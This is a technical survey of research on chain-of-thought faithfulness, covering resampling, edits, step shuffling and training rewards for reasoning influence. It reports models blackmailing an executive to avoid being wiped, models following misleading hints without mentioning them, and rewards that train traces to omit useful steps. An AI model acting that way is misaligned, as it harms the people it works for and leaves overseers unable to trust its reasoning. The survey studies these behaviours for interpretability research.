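An off-policy edit changes a reasoning step to something the model would almost never have written itself, such as "3 × 4 = 14". If the model still gives the same answer, the step may have been unimportant, or the edit may have been too odd for the model to follow. To distinguish these explanations, Macar and colleagues compare off-policy edits with on-policy ones, in which the model writes the replacement.

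The distinction is one of degree, since a model gives nearly every sentence some probability.

Off-policy text can have little effect because a model tends to continue a passage in a way that fits all of it. After thirty sentences in favour of one plan, a stray "but I'm not sure" fits badly, and the most likely continuation may be more of the plan. This can happen even if the model doesn't detect that its reasoning was altered. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they gave to four open reasoning models and asked whether each trace had been changed. Even when warned that a trace might have been altered, the models generally did only slightly better than chance, and they did no better with their own traces than with those of other models. Irrelevant steps were easier to spot. When told that one had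 been inserted, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of traces on a set of exam questions, but they rarely located a deleted or paraphrased step.

### Comparing rollouts with and without a sentence

The basic method compares the answers from two sets of 100 full continuations, or rollouts. In the first set, the model keeps a given sentence and continues from there. In the second, it starts just before that sentence and writes a new one in its place, then everything after it.

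Some of the new sentences will repeat the old one in other words, which reveals little about its importance. Macar and colleagues, following *Thought Anchors*, therefore keep only the rollouts whose new sentence Tᵢ differs in meaning from the original Sᵢ:

importance(Sᵢ) = KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

A is the answer with the original sentence in place, A′ is the answer after resampling, and ≉ means the cosine similarity between the two sentences is below a cut-off.

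*Thought Anchors* applied this method to 20 traces on ten hard mathematics questions. One question asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero, until its thirteenth sentence began converting the number to decimal. The share of rollouts that reached the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. Across the traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had more influence than calculations. When the experimenters instead forced an answer straight after each sentence, calculations had the most influence.

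*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses a signed version of the measure, called advantage. A step's advantage is the probability of reaching the trace's final answer after the step minus the probability just before it. In one geometry trace, a sentence suggesting an error in the problem setup left that probability unchanged, while a similar sentence suggesting an error in the coordinates of point A raised it from about 52% to 94%. In the mathematics traces of one small model, only 1.8% of steps could be shown to change the probability by more than ten percentage points.

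A step can be necessary and still score zero. A model that is certain to work out "3 × 4 = 12" will do so in every rollout, so writing it down doesn't change the expected answer, even though a different number there might have made the answer wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* accepts this consequence, because advantage measures how much a step shifts the expected answer from what it was before the step.

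### Ideas that come back

A model can also return to a deleted idea a few sentences later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the outcomes of several kinds of edits to a single step, including deletion and paraphrase, were highly correlated, and attributes this to redundancy in the rest of the trace.

Macar and colleagues measure this persistence, which they call resilience. They resample from the chosen sentence and search the new text for the closest match to it. If the match is similar enough, they cut the trace there and resample again. The resilience score is the number of times the idea comes back before a resample leaves it out. They also define a stricter measure of importance, which uses only rollouts where the idea is absent throughout:

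importance++(Sᵢ) = KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

Suppose a model must decide whether to refund a customer, and its trace contains the sentence "This purchase is past the 30-day limit." The counts below are made up.

| Rollouts | Refuse | Approve | KL divergence from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that keep the sentence | 80 | 20 | |
| 100 resampled from just before it | 70 | 30 | 0.03 |
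| The 50 of these whose new sentence has a different meaning | 30 | 20 | 0.10 |
| The 20 of those 50 that never mention the limit | 6 | 14 | 0.58 |

The plain importance of the sentence is only 0.10, mainly because the limit reappeared later in 30 of the 50 rollouts, and 24 of those 30 ended in refusal. The stricter measure is almost six times as large.

It may also be too large, because it uses only rollouts selected by what happened after the intervention. Perhaps the model noticed in those 20 rollouts that the item was faulty, and so both approved the refund and left out the limit. Part of the 0.58 would then be the effect of noticing the fault. The plain measure has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a sentence that replaces the limit may add a new consideration as well as remove the old one.

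The cut-off for similarity also matters. Both papers set it at the median similarity in their data, which was 0.8 in *Thought Anchors*. A median depends on the sentences in the dataset and has no fixed relation to whether two sentences express the same idea. "This purchase is within the 30-day limit" shares nearly all its words with the original and may well count as similar, while "she bought it in March" could reintroduce the idea without counting as similar.

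### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario written by Anthropic researchers. In it, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. They used 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and another model classified the rollouts by outcome.

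Many of the traces contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences were the easiest to remove, lasting only about one to four rounds of resampling. On the plain measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. On the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to moving a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50% by two to four percentage points. Inserting more self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail.

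The scores are surprisingly small, since two sets of 100 rollouts from the same even distribution would differ by about 0.01 on average by chance. The published scores may come from pooled counts, or from points where nearly every rollout ended the same way. If nearly every rollout ended the same way, hardly any sentence could have shown much influence, though the planning sentences did score higher on the same measure. The selection problem probably strengthens the finding, because choosing rollouts that never mention survival should tend to exaggerate its effect.

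But removing the sentence doesn't remove the motive, because the emails about the wipe are still in the prompt and the model can act on them without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part. Even if the sentence has no effect on the decision, it could still reveal the motive behind it to someone monitoring the trace.

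### Handwritten and resampled sentences

They then tested whether on-policy text has more effect. They took traces heading for blackmail or whistleblowing and inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ones expressing doubt, ethical concerns or a pause. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy version, they resampled at the chosen point until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning.

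Most of the off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. The resampled ones had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The table shows how often each kind of sentence had no effect on the text right after it, and how often it changed the model's plan. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan. The mathematics results come from a separate test on competition problems.

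| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: none / plan changed | Whistleblowing: none / plan changed | Mathematics: none / plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

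In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. But handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often (64.7% of the time, against 67.4% for resampled ones), so most of the difference is in how often the model acknowledged a sentence but kept its plan. These judgements cover only the 128 characters (roughly 20 words) after the inserted sentence. There is also no comparison with unedited traces, in which plans must sometimes change too.

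The resampled sentences may also have been more specific than the handwritten ones. In one trace, after a passage about whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode, the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative," which objects to that particular idea. The handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to anything, and in one case the model continued discussing Kyle's keycard after it. A model is also more likely to generate doubts where its decision is already uncertain, and the decision should be easier to change there.

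Another result suggests that plausibility isn't the whole explanation. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent compose sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, so it could choose likely ones. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones.

The pattern reversed in mathematics, where handwritten sentences were the least likely to be ignored and resampled ones the most likely. Resampled sentences still had the highest average score on a separate scale of effect size. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than advice about strategy does. Off-policy edits therefore do not always understate the role of a step.

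### Moving a trace to a question without the hint

Resampling can also show how a hidden influence builds up. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint raised that answer's share by at least ten percentage points, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the trace after each sentence in turn, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 answers.

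When part of a hinted trace is transplanted into a prompt without the hint, the hint can affect the answer only through the text of the trace. This measures the hint's indirect effect sentence by sentence. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually as the transplanted part grew longer, with no single decisive sentence. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the model reconsidered less. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases the model's reasoning but the model still works out an answer rather than inventing a justification for one already fixed.

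*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) repeated the procedure with the same model on 40 traces from medical questions. When the misleading cue was made-up clinical evidence, the wrong answer's probability reached 50% about a third of the way through the typical trace. When the cue merely asserted the answer, the probability didn't reach 50% until 72% of the way through. Linzmayer and Elhadad had no matching traces written without a cue, so they note that the late rise may partly reflect how a model ordinarily settles on an answer.

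The same caution applies to the original experiment. Every transplanted trace ended in the hinted answer, so its last sentences would push any model towards that answer. Because the hint only had to add ten percentage points, the model might have written some of these traces anyway. Transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise the hint caused.

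### Decisions with no correct answer

None of these comparisons needs a correct answer, so they also work for matters of judgement. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight resumes on which its decisions varied, and gave each resume four names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. For every combination they generated 500 traces and resampled once from each sentence. A single rollout reveals almost nothing about one sentence, so they grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per resume and averaged:

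Effect(C) = average over the sentences in C of [p(yes | trace up to and including the sentence) − p(yes | trace before it)]

In the reasoning about one resume, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another resume, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview raised that chance by 7.5 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99% of the time, so by correlation alone it would have looked like the most important sentence. It had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

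Some sentences have the opposite effect from what their wording suggests. "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of an interview by about one point for four resumes, although "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points for another. This is probably because the measure compares a sentence with what the model might otherwise have written there. If the earlier reasoning was already unfavorable to the candidate, a sentence with "maybe" could be milder than the usual alternative.

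The clusters also helped to explain bias. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to have effects in the same direction as the difference in decisions. The correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between clusters. In a separate regression without resampling, whether certain kinds of sentence were present accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions on average, and was statistically significant for five of the eight resumes. The regression is weaker causal evidence because an early leaning towards yes or no could produce both the sentences and the decision.

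### Sentences the model always writes

On-policy replacements must come from the model, so they are hard to get when it almost always writes the same thing. If it mentions the 30-day limit in 98% of rollouts, 100 rollouts will contain about two without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that the filtered measure becomes very noisy when so few rollouts remain. Running more rollouts helps but takes a lot of computation. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. For one such trace, running 100 rollouts from every sentence, each half as long as the trace on average, would take about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues name the computation required as the method's main limitation.

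In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use less compute by deleting one step at a time and calculating how much less probable the existing later steps become, without generating new text. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of steps. The method shows which steps support which others in one trace, but not what the model would have written instead. The trace with a gap may also be off-policy.

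Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, replace a step with one that conflicts with the reasoning and let the model continue freely. They use repeated rollouts to estimate the step's probability of necessity and sufficiency. The average on ten questions was 0.41, and it rose to 0.88 after they removed the low-scoring steps. They describe those steps as redundant, but the replacement is off-policy by design, so a low score may only mean that the model detected the conflict and recovered.

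### Inserted instructions that do change the answer

Off-policy text can have very large effects, as Hao and colleagues found with handwritten instructions to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of a list. They used 50 questions and two kinds of hint. The extreme hint was the one about hating humans, and the plausible hint gave a milder reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The table shows how often the expected item still appeared.

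| Model | No hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 followed the extreme hint more often than the plausible one, even though few models would write the extreme hint themselves. The wording may explain this, since the extreme hint used "must" in its instruction to avoid Einstein and ended with "NO Einstein", while the plausible hint used only "should".

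These results are compatible with the weak effects in the blackmail scenario because the inserted texts differed in how specific they were. "But I'm not sure" doesn't specify what the model should do next, whereas Hao and colleagues' hints named the exact change to make. That change was also easy to make, because a list of great scientists has no single correct answer and nothing in the question contradicts a list without Einstein. In contrast, "3 boxes of 4 pens" does contradict a written 14.

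The effect may not be specific to reasoning traces either. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1 and a question about American presidents, Hao and colleagues put an extreme hint against Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or in the trace. The model left Lincoln out every time, but its explanation to the user mentioned the hint only when the hint had been in the user's message.

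In the main experiment, the models cited extreme hints as an influence in 1% to 18% of follow-up answers, and plausible hints in 14% to 71%. These rates may be somewhat too low, because there were as many follow-up answers as hinted responses (30,000). The follow-up answers therefore seem to include cases where the model had already listed the item and had no omission to explain.

Hao and colleagues' experiment shows that text in a trace can control an answer, but not how much the model's own sentences about Einstein mattered before the edit. Resampling is better suited to that question. Handwritten edits are the more relevant test for a teacher or doctor who wants to correct a model by editing its trace, because a person's correction will often be something the model would not have written. They would probably do better to state the change they want than to express a doubt and leave the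 model to work out the rest.

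## Changed answers that come from lost or added information

An edit can change a model's answer even if the model was not reasoning through the steps it had written. Suppose the question doesn't say how many pens the boxes hold, and the model gets the number from a tool and writes "The boxes hold 12 pens" in its trace. If an experimenter deletes that line, the model has to guess the number. If the experimenter adds "so there are 19 pens" at the end, the model can answer 19 by repeating the last number it read. Both edits would raise the flip rate whether the model follows the argument in its trace or only looks up numbers there.

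The deleted line did have causal influence, because the model needed the 12. But the deletion can't show whether the model used the trace as a chain of reasoning or as a notepad. The added line shows less, because it was not in the original trace. A change to 19 is evidence only that the model will use a conclusion written there.

### Copied directions in a driving model

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out copying in a model that makes driving decisions. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as to leave a car park, then writes a trace and a short decision, such as "turn right". In the first experiment, they replaced every trace with the same text, which describes a right-turn exit sign and concludes that the car should turn right. The model's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalizes both missed and false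 decisions, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

The model might have copied "turn right" from the new trace. To test this, Lin and colleagues kept the model's own trace for each image and swapped only the direction words in its conclusion. One edited trace still includes a left-turn sign for the elevator but ends with the conclusion that the car should turn right. The F1 score was 16.80%. They conclude that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning rather than surface patterns in the words.

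This control doesn't exclude copying, because the model can copy the swapped word too. If anything, the result suggests copying, because the description in the edited trace still favoured a left turn. A model that reasoned from the sign to the turn should often have answered "left" despite the last line.

A second task in the same paper supports this reading. The model also had to write the coordinates of a path towards a target, and it couldn't copy these coordinates from the trace. Replacing the trace with a fixed, wrong one raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. When Lin and colleagues instead replaced traces with meaningless padding, the log-probability of the correct output fell by 1.81 for turns, which makes the correct turn about six times less likely, and by 0.09 for paths.

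A better control would change the sign in the description from left to right and delete the conclusion. The model could then answer "right" only by working from the sign to the turn. It would also help to know how often the model gave the inserted direction, since the F1 score could be low either because the model followed that direction or because it was confused.

The model could drive well without a trace. A version trained without traces scored 73.49%, and one trained to give its decision before its explanation scored 74.50%. So the trace could control the decision without improving it.

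But models don't copy every conclusion they read. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, edited models' traces for competition mathematics problems and made the models answer immediately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 91.3% of the problems correctly with its full trace and 4.0% with none. Masking every appearance of the correct answer in the trace lowered accuracy to 73.3%, so the model often relied on seeing the answer there. Inserting the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer appeared had no effect on accuracy. These traces still contained the true answer and all its working, whereas the driving model's edited traces no longer contained the right conclusion.

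### Scrambling the steps

To keep the information in a trace intact, Yu and colleagues shuffle its steps in *CRoS*, counting each non-empty line as one step. The score for a response r with trace s is

F(r) = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(s̃ⱼ)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, s̃ⱼ is the j-th shuffled trace, and M is the number of shuffles, which was two in their experiments. If shuffling makes no difference, the score is zero.

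A random shuffle can leave most lines in order, so Yu and colleagues use Kendall's τ to measure how much of the order survives:

τ = (pairs still in order − pairs now reversed) / all pairs

They look for shuffles with a τ of at most 0.3. With four lines, the order 2, 1, 4, 3 keeps four of the six pairs in order and reverses two, so its τ is 0.33, slightly too high. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 has a τ of zero, which meets the limit.

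To compare this score with older ones, they inserted a sentence that reveals the answer at different positions in a trace, without changing the original steps. They argue that a good measure should give similar scores wherever the sentence goes. The early-answering score, which counts how often the answer changes when the trace is cut short, ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. The added-mistakes score ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the reordering score from 0.07 to 0.12.

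The early-answering result exposes a problem with copying. If the sentence that reveals the answer comes near the start, nearly every shortened trace contains it, and the model can copy the answer. But the narrow range of the reordering score is weak evidence that it is a better measure. A score that was always 0.1 would have an even narrower range and be useless. The scores are also on different scales, since the two older ones are shares of answers that changed, while the reordering score is a difference in log-probability with no fixed maximum. The highest score is 2.7 times the lowest for early answering, 1.5 times for added mistakes and 1.7 times for reordering, so by this comparison the added-mistakes score is the most stable.

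Reordering also has a built-in advantage. Shuffling moves the revealing sentence to a random place, so its original position can affect only the first half of the formula. It is also not obvious that a good measure should ignore that position. A model that reads the answer in the first line needs the following lines less, so a lower early-answering score may be correct.

### Where reordering fails

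A model can use every step of a trace even when the order of the steps doesn't matter. Suppose the trace reads "The red box holds 4. The blue box holds 6. The green box holds 2. That makes 12." Shuffling the first three sentences doesn't change the total, so the reordering score would be close to zero even if the model had taken all three numbers from the trace.

In mathematics, models often seem to need the information in a trace but not the order of its lines. When Chen and colleagues shuffled all the lines of gpt-oss-120b's traces, its accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.9%, although it could hardly answer any of the problems without a trace. Copying a stated answer doesn't explain this result, because shuffling lowered accuracy only from 73.3% to 71.3% when the correct answer was masked. A researcher who only shuffled the lines would therefore conclude that the trace had almost no influence,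 even though removing it shows that the model could hardly do without it.

Order mattered more for programming problems, where shuffling lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points across the three models, although the paper's summary gives the loss as less than half a point. Order may matter more here because the answer to a programming problem is itself a sequence of lines.

A high reordering score is ambiguous too, since order carries information. "Adding these gives 17" refers to different numbers depending on what comes before it, so moving the line changes its meaning. Reordering can also make text harder for a model to follow, even when the logic is unaffected. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports one set of results on logic problems in which shuffling the rules lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 94.5% with four rules, and from 64.0% to 38.2%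 with twelve. These rules were in the question, but a shuffled trace could cause the same difficulty. The answer's probability would then fall because the model couldn't read the trace properly, which is much the same problem that reordering was supposed to solve.

Comparing deleted steps with shuffled steps on the same problems can show how much lost information matters, because shuffling removes nothing. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran both tests on ten models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, using the school word problems of GSM8K. If deletion changed answers mainly by removing facts, shuffling should have changed far fewer. In most models the two rates were close. Deleting a sentence changed 28% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers and shuffling changed 27%, while for DeepSeek-V3.2 the rates were 3.6% and 2.7%. GPT-5.4 was an exception, at 8.8% and 2.5%. The comparison is rough, since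 a deletion affects one sentence and a shuffle can move all of them, but it provides little evidence that lost facts explain most of the changes.

Basu and Chakraborty also asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative. For OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting one sentence of the reasoning changed the answer 88% of the time. When they gave o4-mini only one sentence of its reasoning, it returned to its original answer in 1.6% of cases, even though it could still see the review and guessing would have matched the original answer about half the time. The scoring program probably could not find an answer in many of the replies and counted them as changes. Basu and Chakraborty instead rank o4-mini as the most genuine reasoner of the 16 models they tested.

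### Rewarding a trace for its influence

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a response gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning trace contributed to that answer. Some researchers have therefore added a bonus for traces that influence the answer. Most of these bonuses require only that the answer, or its probability, change. Somov and colleagues, however, could compute the right response to each edit when they trained models on edited rubrics.

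Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define a score called causal importance of reasoning (CIR):

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and pₖ is the probability of the model's answer after the first k of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with each probability treated as the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The score is high if the answer becomes likely only near the end of the trace.

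Delaying the conclusion can therefore raise the CIR score. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.1 up to some point in the trace and 0.9 after it. With base-2 logarithms, CIR is about 0.27 if the jump comes halfway through and about 0.48 if it comes nine tenths of the way through, although the model ends up equally confident in both cases.

A second score, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), instead tests whether the trace contains enough to settle an answer. A program removes the original answer from the trace, and another model then answers once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Even when SR is 1, the first model may not have used the trace at all.

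Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, each with a rule for scoring the answer. Ordinary training lowered CIR on 19 of them and SR on 17. On the puzzles where both scores had ended up low, a version trained to answer without a trace did about 5 percentage points better than the one with traces, but it did 18 points worse on the others. This is good evidence that low scores are informative, because the comparison didn't involve editing traces. When they added CIR or SR to the reward, both scores generally rose, accuracy stayed about the same, and the traces contained more concrete steps.

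In *CRoS*, Yu and colleagues found much worse results with CIR. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on puzzles about family and work relationships and on number grids, then tested it on five other kinds of puzzle. The table gives its results with different rewards. "Hints acknowledged" is the share of traces that mention a misleading hint, out of those where the hint changed the model's answer. "Sycophancy" measures how readily the model gives in to such hints.

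| Reward | Average tokens in trace | Accuracy on other puzzles | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,331 | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Correct answers only | 1,890 | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Plus early answering | 350 | 34.2% | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Plus CIR | 316 | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Plus added mistakes | 754 | 43.0% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| Plus reordering | 1,762 | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

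Early answering and CIR both reward traces that lead to a different answer when cut short. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out useful information, which made its answer closer to a guess and easier to change. Some of the shortening could be harmless, since cutting a trace is also more likely to change the answer if the model has stopped rechecking finished answers. But only 27% of traces explicitly derived the final answer after training with early answering, and 30% after training with CIR, compared with 74% for reordering.

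The two papers conflict less than they seem to. On new puzzles of the kinds used in training, Gemma scored 32.5% with CIR and 34.5% with the reward for correct answers only. Most of the loss appeared on other kinds of puzzle, whereas Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tracked accuracy on the tasks they were training on. The two papers also used different models. The weight of the bonus matters less, at least for CIR. In their main comparison, Yu and colleagues gave the older scores more than three times the weight of reordering, but CIR still lowered accuracy when they gave it the same weight as reordering.

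The added-mistakes reward is higher when an inserted error changes the model's answer, so a model that catches errors gets less reward. The share of traces with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. In a number game, the share of steps that contained a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Accuracy on the other puzzles was still slightly higher than with ordinary training.

### What the reordering reward improved

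The gain in accuracy from reordering is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The 46.8% comes from 500 questions, so its standard error is about 2 points. When Yu and colleagues used 2,500 questions, the lead over training on correct answers alone shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3. A larger Gemma model gained 2.0 points.

The gain also depends on how they turned the score into a reward. They ranked the correct responses to each question and rewarded the rank, because raw scores vary in scale from question to question. Rewarding raw scores at a higher weight gave an average accuracy across difficulty levels of 34.5%, below the 38.0% from rewarding correct answers alone. Rewarding ranks at that same higher weight gave 39.8%.

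Yu and colleagues calculate the score with a frozen copy of the model from before training. The reward therefore favours traces whose order affects that copy. The trained model may use those traces differently, so even a large gain would not show that it relied more on its own trace.

The increase in acknowledged hints is more convincing. Under a stricter rule, which counted a trace only if it mentioned the hint's source or the answer the hint supplied, the rate was 26.0% with reordering and 13.3% with ordinary training. Longer traces don't explain the difference, since ordinary training produced slightly longer ones.

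But acknowledging a hint doesn't stop a model from following it. When given a question about the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, the model trained with reordering worked out the right answer, 0.234375, then wrote that the metadata suggested 0.24609375, and gave that instead. Its sycophancy rate was 21.8%, about twice that of the untrained model. Multiplying each model's sycophancy rate by the share of its traces that didn't mention the hint gives a rough estimate of how often it followed a hint without mentioning it. The result is about 14% for reordering, 11% for ordinary training and 8% for the untrained model. The acknowledgement rate had improved, but a supervisor would probably have faced more cases of the model following a hint without mentioning it, because the model followed hints much more often.

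Refusals also fell. On a set of questions with no known answer, the untrained model declined to answer 11.3% of the time, the ordinarily trained one 7.6%, and the one trained with reordering 4.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is more likely to carry whatever it writes there into its answer. The sycophancy results fit this explanation. All four rewards based on a change in the answer raised sycophancy above its level under ordinary training, while SR, which doesn't test for such a change, left it at the untrained model's 10.6%. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar link across 11 models. Models that depended more on single steps also agreed more often with a wrong conclusion, but the correlation of 0.53 was not statistically significant with so few models.

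### Irrelevant facts and unlearned steps

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) count a step as influential if replacing it with an irrelevant fact makes the original answer less likely. The fact comes from the same broad subject. The model rewrites it in the style of the trace, then continues from there. A score of 1 means the original answer has become about 2.7 times less likely.

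They then fine-tuned models on the continuations that scored between 0.5 and 8. Lower-scoring ones, they explain, typically ignored or corrected the irrelevant fact, so the method discards many examples of good judgement. This may teach a model to be easier to distract, much as the added-mistakes reward did. Scores also rose on a test that only cut the trace short, which suggests that distraction doesn't fully explain the gains, though truncation can also change answers by removing information.

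Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, and their error ranges for the two figures don't overlap. The model's accuracy rose from 77% to 84% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

Another approach is to leave the text alone. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, alter a copy of the model so that it becomes less likely to write a particular step. They give both versions the trace up to that step and compare their confidence in the answer the original model would give at that point:

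credit = |ℓ(original model) − ℓ(altered model)|

As before, ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The altered model's input contains no inserted error to detect or copy, and no gap. But it doesn't contain the step either, so the score measures how much the computation behind the step matters, whether or not the written words had any effect. Altering a model can also damage unrelated abilities. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared accuracy on 25 unrelated problems after removing high-credit steps and after removing low-credit steps, and found it similar.

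They use the credit to shorten traces. When a response is correct, training reinforces low-credit steps less and protects high-credit steps from the length penalty. This cut average response length by up to 62% and raised accuracy by up to 8.4 points. A shorter trace is therefore not always a sign that a reward has gone wrong, because much depends on which steps are removed.

Basu and Chakraborty tried the most direct reward, a bonus whenever dropping a step changes the answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 school word problems and compared methods by average reward. They did not repeat their step-deletion test after training, so it is unclear whether the model came to depend more on its steps.

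All of these methods used training questions with checkable answers. Li and colleagues trained on mathematics, and Swaroop and colleagues combined arithmetic with science and common-sense questions that have a single correct answer. The influence scores mostly require only the model's own answer, so a researcher could also calculate them for an essay or a piece of advice. Yu and colleagues chose puzzles with one correct answer for their main training runs because, if a question has several good answers, an edit may only move the model from one of them to another.

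## Open-ended tasks with no agreed effect of an edit

People often ask language models for things that have no single correct answer, such as advice, a view on a legal dispute, a review of a scientific paper or an explanation of why the climate is warming. They also give models tasks to carry out, such as finding out why a database has stopped updating. A researcher can edit the reasoning in any of these cases and compare the answers. Somov and colleagues could also compute the answer that the edited reasoning implied, by adding up the marks on a rubric, but nobody can do that for these tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that researchers have done little work on faithfulness in open-ended tasks, and that existing measures don't transfer to them easily.

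Open-ended tasks have no counterfactual target, meaning no agreed answer that the model should give after an edit, because no rule leads from the steps to the answer. For example, there is no set amount by which a reviewer's opinion of a paper should fall when one of its experiments turns out to be weak. Several answers may also be acceptable, so a model can move from one to another for reasons unrelated to the edit. Reasons combine in different ways even within one field. In law, a claim for breach of contract fails if there was no contract, however strong the rest of the case is, while a judge choosing a sentence weighs many factors against each other. There is also no sharp line between the same answer and a different one, so "accept" and "accept if the authors redo the second experiment" could count as either. With agents, two runs can reach the same diagnosis through different actions,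 or take the same action for different reasons.

### One reason out of four

Suppose someone asks a model whether to take a job in another city. The model recommends taking it and gives four reasons: the pay is higher, the city is closer to family, the commute is shorter and the prospects are better. An experimenter then edits the first reason to say that the pay is lower.

Whether the advice should change depends on how the model combines its reasons. It might add them up, with a weight of 3 for pay, 2 for family, 2 for the commute and 1 for prospects, and subtract 3 for the trouble of moving. The total is 8 − 3 = 5, and the model recommends the job whenever the total is above zero. If the pay is lower, its 3 points count against the job, the total falls to −1 and the advice changes. Reversing any other single reason leaves the total at 1 or 3, so the advice stays the same. Deleting any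 single reason also leaves the advice the same, because the total is still at least 2.

| How the model decides | Single reversals that change its advice, out of four |
|---|---|
| Adds up the weights | 1 (pay) |
| Looks only at pay | 1 (pay) |
| Recommends the job if at least one reason holds | 0 |
| Recommends the job only if all four reasons hold | 4 |

All four models base their advice entirely on the written reasons, yet their flip rates range from 0% to 100%. The first two give identical results, although one adds up all the reasons and the other uses only pay, ignoring three of them. Reversing family and commute together would distinguish them, because the first model's total would fall to −3 and its advice would flip, while the pay-only model's advice would stay the same. The pens problem also involved overdetermination, but there an experimenter could work out what each combination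 of edits implied. That isn't possible here, because the weights are made up and nobody knows the real ones.

Measuring the probability of "take the job" would help, because every reversal lowers it even when the advice stays the same. Macar and colleagues used a similar measure in their resume study, which needed only the probability of an interview before and after a sentence. Such a measure can show that a reason affects the answer, but not whether it has as much effect as it should.

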